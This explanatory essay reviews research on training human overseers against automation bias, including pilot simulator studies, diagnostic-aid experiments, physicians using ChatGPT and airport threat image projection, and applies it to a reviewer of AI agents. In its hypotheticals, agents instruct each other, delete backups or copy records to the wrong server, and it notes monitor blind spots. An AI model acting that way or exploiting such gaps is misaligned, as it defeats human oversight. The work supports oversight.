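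Most of these experiments also tell people about the stakes in advance. The students knew they were taking an exam, and Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants could see how high up they were. The reviewer has no such cue, because a real alert looks like the thousands of harmless ones. Until she suspects that it is real, she feels little of the pressure that an experimenter would create, and the habits she formed while handling harmless alerts are likely to matter more than her ability to stay calm. Pressure becomes important once she realises the alert is real, when she may have only two minutes left.

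Plant and hospital records cover real emergencies, but surprise, unusual conditions and imperfect record-keeping make it hard to isolate the effect of danger. Researchers could better separate the effect of stakes from that of surprise by comparing minor and severe unexpected events at the same workplace, recorded by the same instruments. Staff would be equally unprepared for both, so a difference in their first response would be easier to attribute to the danger. Severe events would still differ in other ways, such as by setting off more alarms at once, and there would be very few of them to compare.

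## Does emergency practice hold up when the emergency is unexpected?

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, usually knowing which one is coming and when. In "The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events" (2013), NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this practice prepares pilots. In a realistic simulator, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies as they had practised them, and then the same emergencies in unfamiliar circumstances.

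Eighteen pilots faced three emergencies: a stall (the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency that matched their training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors in the unfamiliar versions, according to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that pilots responded more slowly to the unexpected versions and followed the procedures less well.

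The same pilots flew both versions, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result. Because everyone passed the familiar version, an airline could not have used it to predict which pilots would struggle with the unfamiliar one. Similarly, a perfect score on the hypothetical reviewer's sixty practice alerts would not predict how she would handle an unfamiliar alert if all sixty followed patterns her trainers had just shown her.

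The unfamiliar versions were less predictable and also differed from what pilots had practised, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Annemarie Landman, a human factors researcher in the Netherlands, and her colleagues made a smaller change. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in two conditions. In one, the stall came when the instructions had led them to expect it. In the other, it came about five seconds before they reached a landmark, while the researchers distracted them by asking how sick they felt, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. The distraction may explain part of the drop, but people at work are often busy with something else when an emergency begins.

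### Missing a problem or misdiagnosing it

Geven argued that ordinary drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in its many forms. *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge* (Clewley and Nixon, 2020) suggests that this matters because people recognise typical members of a category most easily. For example, a robin is easier to recognise as a bird than a penguin is. Similarly, a pilot who knows exactly what to do in a stall may fail to recognise an unusual one.

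Drills can also make one explanation come to mind too readily. Pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality during take-off as an engine failure, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*. That is a good guess in a simulator, where engine failures are a standard exercise, but many other things can go wrong on a real runway.

PsyPost describes an eye-tracking study that helps distinguish failing to notice an emergency from misdiagnosing it. When pilots expected a stall, all of them correctly lowered the nose and none pulled back the throttle. When the stall was unexpected, some pulled back the throttle after hearing the warning horn, and some did not lower the nose. Those who pulled back the throttle had spent longer looking at the flight instruments, which suggests that they knew something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Those who did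 not lower the nose had spent less time looking at the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator, and may not have noticed the problem at first.

The two failures need different training. If the reviewer dismisses an alert about two agents passing each other instructions, she needs practice recognising such exchanges as trouble. If she sees that something is wrong but blames a stolen password, she may reset the password and let both agents continue. Showing her more alarming examples might help her notice the problem, but would not teach her to tell a stolen password from agents instructing each other.

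Pilots can handle unusual situations that their training has covered. Gawron and Jones (2002) found that all 40 pilots recovered from an upset caused by wind shear. But their recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate, and very few thought to correct a roll by using different amounts of power on each side. Their performance in one emergency therefore did not reliably predict their performance in another.

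### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. Diarra and colleagues explain that either can happen without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably. For example, a loud noise can startle someone who has been warned about it, while a subtle fault, or the absence of something expected, can surprise a pilot without startling them.

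The startle reflex begins in the face about 14 milliseconds after the event. Diarra and colleagues report that it disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and that people may still process information poorly 30 to 60 seconds later. A threat that persists can turn startle into a full stress response. Surprise varies more in how long it lasts, because the person has to find a new explanation for what is happening, and this takes longer the further reality is from what they expected. Meanwhile, the most noticeable information may hold their attention even if something else is more important.

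Startle and surprise are hard to tell apart after an accident. In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he needed to lower the nose. The plane crashed, killing 50 people. Diarra and colleagues cite an account that describes his response as an instinctive reaction to being startled. He may also have misunderstood the situation, and nobody can now measure whether the startle or the misunderstanding had more effect.

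Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise in a simulator. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a display that went blank and cargo that broke loose. As they flew, they heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower answers suggested the event had left them less able to process other information. After each flight, pilots rated how startled and surprised they had been.

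Pilots answered about 49 milliseconds more slowly for each additional point on the five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for startle and differences between the scenarios. But the more surprising scenarios tended to slow pilots more, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect of surprise. Surprise is likely to matter most for whether pilots understand what has gone wrong, but the button task measured their spare mental capacity instead.

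A delay of 49 milliseconds would make no difference to a reviewer with four minutes to save the backups, and her alerts are unlikely to startle her much because they appear silently on a screen. Surprise is the greater concern because she may spend three of the four minutes working out why an agent with permission to read a file is deleting it. Failures that raise no alert will surprise her only if she notices that something expected, such as a nightly backup, hasn't happened.

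### Practising without knowing what comes next

Landman's team also tested whether less predictable practice better prepares pilots for a surprise. Twenty airline pilots, split into two groups of ten, learned to fly an unfamiliar twin-engine propeller aircraft in a simulator. Both groups spent about half an hour practising 14 short flights with an engine or rudder failure.

Before each new exercise, the predictable group learned what would fail and how to respond, and then repeated much the same flight several times. The varied group knew only that something would go wrong, and received the explanation after their first attempt. For this group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the side of the aircraft affected, the wind and the visibility. As expected, the varied group generally took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged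 the two courses by practice results could easily have preferred the predictable one, even though it was worse.

The main test combined problems the pilots had practised separately. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, the rudder later became much less effective, and the pilots had to land. At low speed, the stronger engine can roll the aircraft faster than the controls can correct, and adding power to that engine makes the roll worse. A pilot therefore has to keep the speed up or use little power.

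| Result in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the stronger engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 24.1 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Average surprise, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

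Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three added power when the aircraft stopped responding, which made things worse. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified either failure. However, several pilots never named the rudder failure, so the times for that failure come from only five pilots in one group and seven in the other. The varied group's clearest advantage was in handling the aircraft after a failure.

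That advantage seems to depend on having practised the relevant principle. The pilots also faced a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to their practice. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that varied practice makes people better at handling surprises in general.

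With only ten pilots in each group, the true benefit could be much smaller than the results suggest. The test came shortly after practice, so it does not show how much the pilots would have remembered months later. Nobody can tell whether less warning, more variety or the mixed order helped, because the varied group got all three together. The other group's practice was very repetitive, so a course that already includes some variety would probably gain less.

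### When the practised response is wrong

Practice can also make performance worse, an effect researchers call negative transfer. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into turbulence from another aircraft shortly after leaving New York. The pilot at the controls used the rudder so forcefully in both directions that part of the tail broke off, and the plane crashed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, named the design of the rudder system and the airline's training programme as contributing factors. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) quotes the NTSB's criticism of an unrealistic simulator exercise in which the flight controls were inhibited. The NTSB thought the exercise could have taught the pilot to associate this kind of turbulence with aggressive recovery,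 and to use the controls in ways that worked in the simulator but were dangerous in the air. It worded this cautiously because investigators could not establish what the pilot would have done without the exercise.

There is little experimental evidence on how often this happens. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratory settings that had little in common with how professionals such as pilots train. Several suggest that the risk is greatest when two situations look alike but work differently. For example, a pilot may carry a habit from one aircraft to another with a similar cockpit but slightly different procedures. Varied practice does not always prevent negative transfer. In one experiment that Pennings and colleagues cite, both too little and too much variety led to it.

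In interviews, ten training experts, eight of them from aviation, worried most about rushed training, instructors who did not understand a simulator's limits, and how to put trainees in danger realistically. The interviews did not measure how often training causes harm.

Pilots should respond to a stall warning at once, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to ignore the warning and let the stall develop. *Negative transfer of training*, a Dutch simulator study of such exercises, compared two ways of teaching recovery. Pilots trained by a method called "Freeze" tended to push the nose down more aggressively in a surprise stall, while those given "Dynamic" training tended to be better at distinguishing real stalls from false ones. These differences were only trends. An AI course could create a similar conflict. If the reviewer has to let practice agents run past the first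 alert to investigate the damage, she may also learn that she need not respond to the first alert at once.

A practised response can also be right in most cases but harmful in an unusual one. For example, a reviewer may have learned to pause any suspicious agent immediately. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer database, pausing it could leave both copies incomplete.

Practised habits can save lives when the emergency matches the practice. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (2018), Ranaudo, a former NASA pilot, describes taking off into cloud with 17 passengers in 1983. The right engine began to surge, and he shut it down automatically, as he had done many times in the simulator, then landed safely. He had little time to think, and a pilot without that habit might have shut down the wrong engine. We can't tell from one success how often habits help, but some repetitive drilling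 still makes sense for emergencies that people can identify easily and must deal with in seconds.

### Exercises that everyone knows are coming

Organisations also use exercises to judge whether they are ready for an emergency. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* (2016), written by Lochbaum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticises the exercises that US nuclear plants hold every two years. Plants schedule them many months in advance, on weekdays during working hours, so everyone important is available. The exercises nearly always end within a few hours, too soon to test whether people can keep going through a long accident.

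Lochbaum also describes a test at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Each operator had a colleague who followed the written procedure and checked every step, and the group had rehearsed in a simulator two days beforehand. During the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor who was watching noticed. The operator then turned it the wrong way three more times. Reactor power rose by 8 percent, though the test should not have changed it.

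Some of the people in the real test had missed the rehearsals. Even with full attendance, the rehearsals would have been a poor test of the checkers, because they had no mistake to catch when the operators performed a step correctly. A company that rehearses with well-behaved AI agents would learn equally little about its reviewers.

Announced exercises still have some value. A team that cannot restore the backups after weeks of preparation is very unlikely to manage it without warning. Success is much weaker evidence of readiness, because a real failure may happen when the most experienced reviewer is asleep. Lochbaum suggests removing one or two key people from an exercise, delaying others as if they had been called in at night, and changing shifts partway through. These changes test whether the organisation can cope without its best team, but they do not make the exercise a surprise.

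Even the experiments on surprise share this problem to some extent. Landman's pilots knew that they were in a simulator and had just practised failures, and on average they rated the events in the main test as only moderately surprising. Chen and colleagues had explained startle and surprise to their pilots before the flights, and they note that the pilots knew there was no real threat. A failure during an uneventful flight, months after the last exercise, would probably be more surprising, so these studies may understate how much surprise harms performance, by an unknown amount. But the simulator biases described earlier could also make people careless, leading them to make more mistakes than they would in a real emergency.

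### When the automation itself is failing

A simulator study at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory comes closer to AI oversight, because the pilots had to discover a problem that failing automation obscured. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) studied 20 Airbus A330 pilots flying in ten crews. The pilots knew researchers would observe them but not what the scenario would involve.

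Before an Atlantic flight, the crews learned that one of the aircraft's two fuel management computers was out of service, which the rules allow. The automatic fuel management then failed in flight, obscuring a leak of 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second, or more than five tonnes an hour. Crews could easily blame the computers for the strange readings, but they also needed to find the leak and decide where to land.

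Mohrmann and colleagues found that crews performed better when they understood the fuel system and its diagnostic procedures and had a suitable level of trust in the automation. The study had only ten crews and no comparison group, so the results do not show that teaching these things would produce the same improvement. Still, they suggest that an overseer needs to know how the system works as well as how to respond when it fails.

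That knowledge is harder to give someone reviewing an AI agent. Engineers can draw the pipes and tanks of an A330, but no diagram shows why an agent chose a particular command. The reviewer can still learn about the software around the agent, such as which files the agent can reach, what the monitor checks and what happens when she pauses a job. This would help her narrow down the causes of an unfamiliar failure, even if she could not explain the agent's behaviour.

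Varied practice could also help her if the new failure shares a principle with the ones she has practised. Suppose she has seen stolen passwords, leaked keys and overly broad permissions in many forms, and has learned to ask whether an agent should have the access it is using. Asking that could help her catch two agents passing each other instructions if one is using the other's permissions. It would not help if both had legitimate access and were leading each other into a bad decision.

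AI systems also change in ways that make negative transfer more likely. A company can replace the model behind an agent without changing the screen where the reviewer reads its logs. She would then be like a pilot moving between two aircraft that have similar cockpits but behave differently. Her habits may be least reliable in the weeks after an update, when nothing on her screen gives her a reason to doubt them.

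## Does seeing a system fail in training make people check it?

Trainers could teach the hypothetical reviewer to doubt her monitoring program before it fails in real use, either by warning her that it makes mistakes or by letting it make some during practice. In "Misuse of Automated Decision Aids" (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared these approaches in an experiment with 24 participants. People who had experienced failures in training checked the system more than people who had only heard about them.

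Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, a task that Manzey's group in Berlin reused in later experiments. The system normally ran by itself. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. Participants could accept the diagnosis or first verify it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. In the later experiments they also had small side tasks, such as recording a reading every minute, and checking the diagnosis took time away from them.

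One group learned only that the aid might fail, while the other also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The people who had seen wrong diagnoses skipped fewer checks in the test, though Bahner, Hüper and Manzey caution that such training may not remove complacency completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about a fifth of the 24 participants followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Because that is only five people, the experiment is much better evidence that the training increased checking than that it stopped people from following wrong advice.

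### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

In another 2008 experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied faults that the aid failed to detect (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). They warned all 23 engineering students in their analysis that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. About half of the students then trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest trained with one that caught all ten. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth.

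Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had also experienced missed faults. The groups were small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had experienced missed faults had also looked at the readings more often while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment doesn't show how much a warning achieves by itself, but the warning alone was not enough to prepare most students.

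The two groups performed similarly once the warned group had also experienced a failure. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the warned group and 18 percent of the other group failed to respond. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from their training. However, the first failure the reviewer experiences on the job might be the loss of the backups, so it would be much better for her to experience a failure on a course first.

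At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but gave the wrong cause, and 74 percent of students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had made students watch the system more closely when there was no alarm, but it hadn't made them more suspicious of the diagnosis that came with an alarm. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses verified later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the readings more often when the aid reported no fault.

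The students' behaviour was fairly sensible, since they had no evidence that the other function was unreliable. People who distrusted every part of a system after one failure would waste time checking the parts that worked. But trainers can't expect showing one dramatic failure to make people cautious about the whole system. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each automated function and the ways it can fail.

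In "Experience of Automation Failures in Training" (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested how different failures in training affected people after a longer delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. Some worked with a fully reliable system, some with one that missed faults and some with one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone did a three-hour test that included both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis.

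Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. People who had trained with missed faults showed especially high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. This may be because they had learned to worry about the system only when it raised no alarm, so an alarm made them think it was working properly.

The reviewer's monitoring program also has two functions, raising alerts and labeling each one by risk. If the program misses several stolen passwords during her course, she may start reading logs that it hasn't flagged. But if it labels the one alert that matters "low risk", she could still accept that label without checking it.

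### Checking without noticing

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 20 percent of the students who ordered the wrong repair had first looked at all the readings that proved the diagnosis wrong. The share was higher in the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

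The time people spent on each reading suggests that those who followed the wrong diagnosis were carrying out the checks from their training without thinking about the results. They spent no longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis than on readings that had matched earlier, correct diagnoses. People who realised that the diagnosis was wrong slowed down sharply when they reached the contradictory readings.

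The researchers investigated this further in an experiment with 88 engineering students, which *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary checks and five had made them all.

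Four of those five could not correctly report the readings they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. By contrast, 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. The numbers are small, but inattention explains these errors better than a deliberate decision to trust the aid over the evidence.

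The reviewer's employer could check for this kind of inattention by occasionally asking her, right after a decision, where an agent had copied the files. A record of which logs she opened would not reveal it. A sudden increase in the time she spends on an odd log would also suggest that she is paying attention.

### Programmers and silent defects

In the spacecraft simulation, people learned which readings would confirm or disprove each diagnosis, but people who oversee AI agents often have to work out for themselves what would reveal a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 36 people did this when a coding agent wrote small programs for them.

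Participants, who all knew at least basic Python programming, completed two rounds of three tasks each. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. A visible failure caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment explaining the problem, while a program with a silent defect passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct program.

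In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had done, and many learned from this that they had unknowingly handed over a defective program. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects in each round.

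| What participants did | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the program beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed by another route.)

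In the second round, participants were better at recognising a defect from the evidence they had produced. They also seemed to choose more relevant checks, but that difference could be due to chance. Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so Dissanayake and colleagues would have found no improvement if they had counted only whether people checked the agent's work.

The feedback may have caused the improvement. One participant told the researchers that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly in the second. But every participant received feedback, so the researchers could not measure how much people would have improved just from doing three similar tasks. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task, but only 8 percent in a task where the agent merged gym classes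 that ran back to back. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, so an easier second round is unlikely to explain it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely changed after the feedback. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, because people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other usually rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed. The reviewer's manager might therefore learn more if he or she asked which alerts the reviewer checked less carefully than usual, rather than whether she is confident in her decisions.

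Silent defects were far more common in this study than real problems are in the reviewer's queue. Of every three tasks, one had a silent defect and another had a visible failure, so a suspicious participant was usually right. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the program. If the reviewer spent 10.8 minutes on each of her forty daily alerts, she would need more than seven hours a day, nearly all of it on harmless cases, so she could not keep up the suspicion that worked in the experiment.

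The stakes were also low. One participant, who felt the tasks were unimportant and not worth much effort, said they would check more in a serious task. The study may therefore understate how carefully people check important work, though it probably overstates how often they would look for defects that almost never occur.

### Physicians trained in AI literacy

A trial in Pakistan tested whether a much longer course protects professionals from wrong advice. It ran from June to August 2025, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The medical digest NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme and then worked on six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70 percent did. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive suggestions that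 either were error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a planned course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. This was meant to be more than a brief warning, but the physicians who received flawed suggestions still had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

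The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3 percent with flawed suggestions and 84.9 percent with error-free ones, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. It also reports a 14-point reduction, which may be adjusted for other differences. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate with flawed suggestions. Errors appeared in only three of the six cases. If the suggestions in the other three worked equally well for both groups, the average gap in the affected cases would be about 23 points.

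In the trial, wrong advice still led physicians into errors after 20 hours of training. Every physician took the course, so there is no untrained group to show how many errors it prevented, if any. The trial therefore cannot establish AI-Rx's conclusion that automation bias isn't an education problem.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. It compared wrong advice with correct advice, and part of the gap could exist because one group had correct answers in every case, even if the wrong answers misled nobody.

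Some of the same researchers then tried warning physicians about each case as they worked. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for its advice. Three other language models produced the ratings.

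Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The traffic light indicated which advice to doubt in the case at hand, which a general course cannot do. Since both groups had AI training, the result also suggests that the training had left room for improvement. But a traffic light helps only if the other models detect the error, and it is another automated system that physicians may trust too much. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make the physician more confident in the wrong advice.

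Trainers have also begun to combine general instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. To compare the approaches properly, researchers would need to give some students only the lecture, let others experience errors, and test both groups on errors they had not seen.

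### How long does the extra checking last?

In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, the effect of one failure lasted for a whole session. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

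In the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. The difference persisted through all 20 correct diagnoses, even though the students gradually regained their trust in the aid. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the system.

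The coding study suggests that extra scrutiny can fade much sooner. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the visible failure made participants more careful and that a single success reassured them.

The 9.1 percent comes from six participants, who did their tasks in the same order in both rounds. They may have been less skilled than the others, or tired, since the silent defect was always their last task of the round. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 41 percent.

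The explanation also has a problem. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed about 39 percent of defects. If a success had only erased the effect of the failure, the rate should have fallen back to roughly 39 percent, not to 9. A success after a failure may reassure people more than a success alone, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

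If the two studies differ, the type of failure could be the reason. Reichenbach's students saw a wrong diagnosis and later had to catch another, using checks they had learned. In the coding study, the automatic checks exposed the visible failure and a comment explained it. That gives people little practice at finding a defect that passes the checks, and might teach them that bad programs usually fail the checks. Similarly, a course in which every practice problem ends with a red warning on the screen could teach the reviewer that problems usually come with a warning.

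Neither study followed people beyond the session. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested people a week after training and found that the type of failure they had seen in training still affected how they responded, but the differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour test. These experiments therefore give trainers some evidence that the effect of experiencing a failure can last a week, but don't show whether it lasts the year that may pass before the reviewer's next real alert.

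Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate". But a drop from 9 errors to 2 between groups of equal size would be well worth having if it held up outside the laboratory.

Knowledge of where a system fails could last longer than suspicion, because a person can use it without feeling suspicious all day. The evidence for this is indirect. In the coding study, people who understood the work better fixed more of the agent's silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and they differed in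 more than their knowledge.

A reviewer who gets only a general warning knows that the monitoring program can be wrong, but not what to look for in the next log. If she knows that the program cannot read messages between two agents, she can read those messages herself whenever both agents have access to customer records. She can use that knowledge months after her course, as long as it remains true. If an update lets the program read the messages but makes it worse at detecting stolen passwords, she will check the wrong thing until someone tells her.

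## Do planted test alerts keep people watchful at work?

After the course ends, an employer can keep exposing the reviewer to failures by planting artificial alerts among her real ones. Suppose one of her forty alerts this afternoon is planted. A trainer has written a log in which an agent copies customer records to the wrong server. The alert arrives in the same queue and format as the rest, and she doesn't know it is a test. She reads the log and decides whether to stop the agent. The software records her decision, then tells her that the alert was artificial and whether she was right.

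An employer might plant test alerts to keep a worker attentive or to measure how attentive she is. The alerts keep her attentive only if they help her catch more real problems. They measure her attention if people who catch planted problems also tend to catch real ones, even if the tests improve nobody's performance. If she catches more planted alerts each month, that doesn't prove the alerts do either, because she may have learned what the tests look like.

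### Artificial signals for radar and sonar operators

In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Garvey, Taylor and Newlin had already written about artificial signals as an aid to monitoring in 1959, and Wilkinson applied them to an inspection task in 1964. Laboratory studies from this period and later often found that people detected more signals when researchers mixed in artificial ones.

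Artificial signals could help by giving the observer something to do during a quiet watch. They also make feedback possible, since nobody can tell a radar operator that he missed a submarine nobody else saw. And they make signals seem more common, so observers have less reason to become stricter about what they report as the watch goes on. This last effect can raise detections merely by making observers more willing to report a signal, so a study has to count false alarms and score real signals separately from artificial ones.

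Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) applied the method to sonar operators in "Countering Loss of Vigilance in Sonar Watchstanding Using Signal Injection and Performance Feedback". Monitoring is a main duty for sonar operators, as it is for the reviewer, and both may wait a long time for anything to happen. But engineers know what a submarine's echo looks like and can copy it closely, while a trainer can copy only the AI failures that somebody has already seen or imagined.

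### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted tests on a much larger scale. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag as a security officer inspects it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the officer must check the image again without the fake, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. According to Hofer and Schwaninger in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, an officer who takes too long to spot a planted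 weapon gets a message saying they missed it.

The images let officers see weapons more often and give them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. They also produce a score, and under European Union rules an officer who scores below a set minimum must have more training. At many airports, the officer must then pass a test before returning to work.

The evidence that officers' scores on planted images predict how well they find real items is stronger than the evidence that planted images keep them attentive. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images inspected by 728 officers over four years at one European airport. They compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. Officers who found more planted weapons were also more likely to find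 the real items. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. If the average officer passes a test 79 percent of the time, this officer would pass it about 85 percent of the time.

Officers found 79 percent of real test items and a larger share of planted weapons. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who scores 90 percent on planted images should not expect to detect 90 percent of real threats. The score is more useful for comparing officers, or the same officers over time, than for estimating how many weapons get through. Even these comparisons may not be reliable everywhere. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mitroff and others that found a moderate correlation between planted-image scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

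None of this shows that planted images help officers find real weapons. Every officer in the study by Buser and colleagues worked with planted images, so there was no comparison group without them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* says only that they may help. Weapons also remain rare even with planted images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system added a weapon to 2.9 percent of bags, a rate at which people in laboratory studies missed many targets. But 2.9 percent could still be a large improvement on a rate close to zero.

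### When planted cases compete with other work

Each planted alert takes up reviewer time that could be used for other work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether radiologists' time would be better spent on planted tumours than on second opinions. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each breast X-ray and a third settles disagreements. If only one radiologist read each image, the time saved could go to reading planted images that contain a tumour, known as catch trials.

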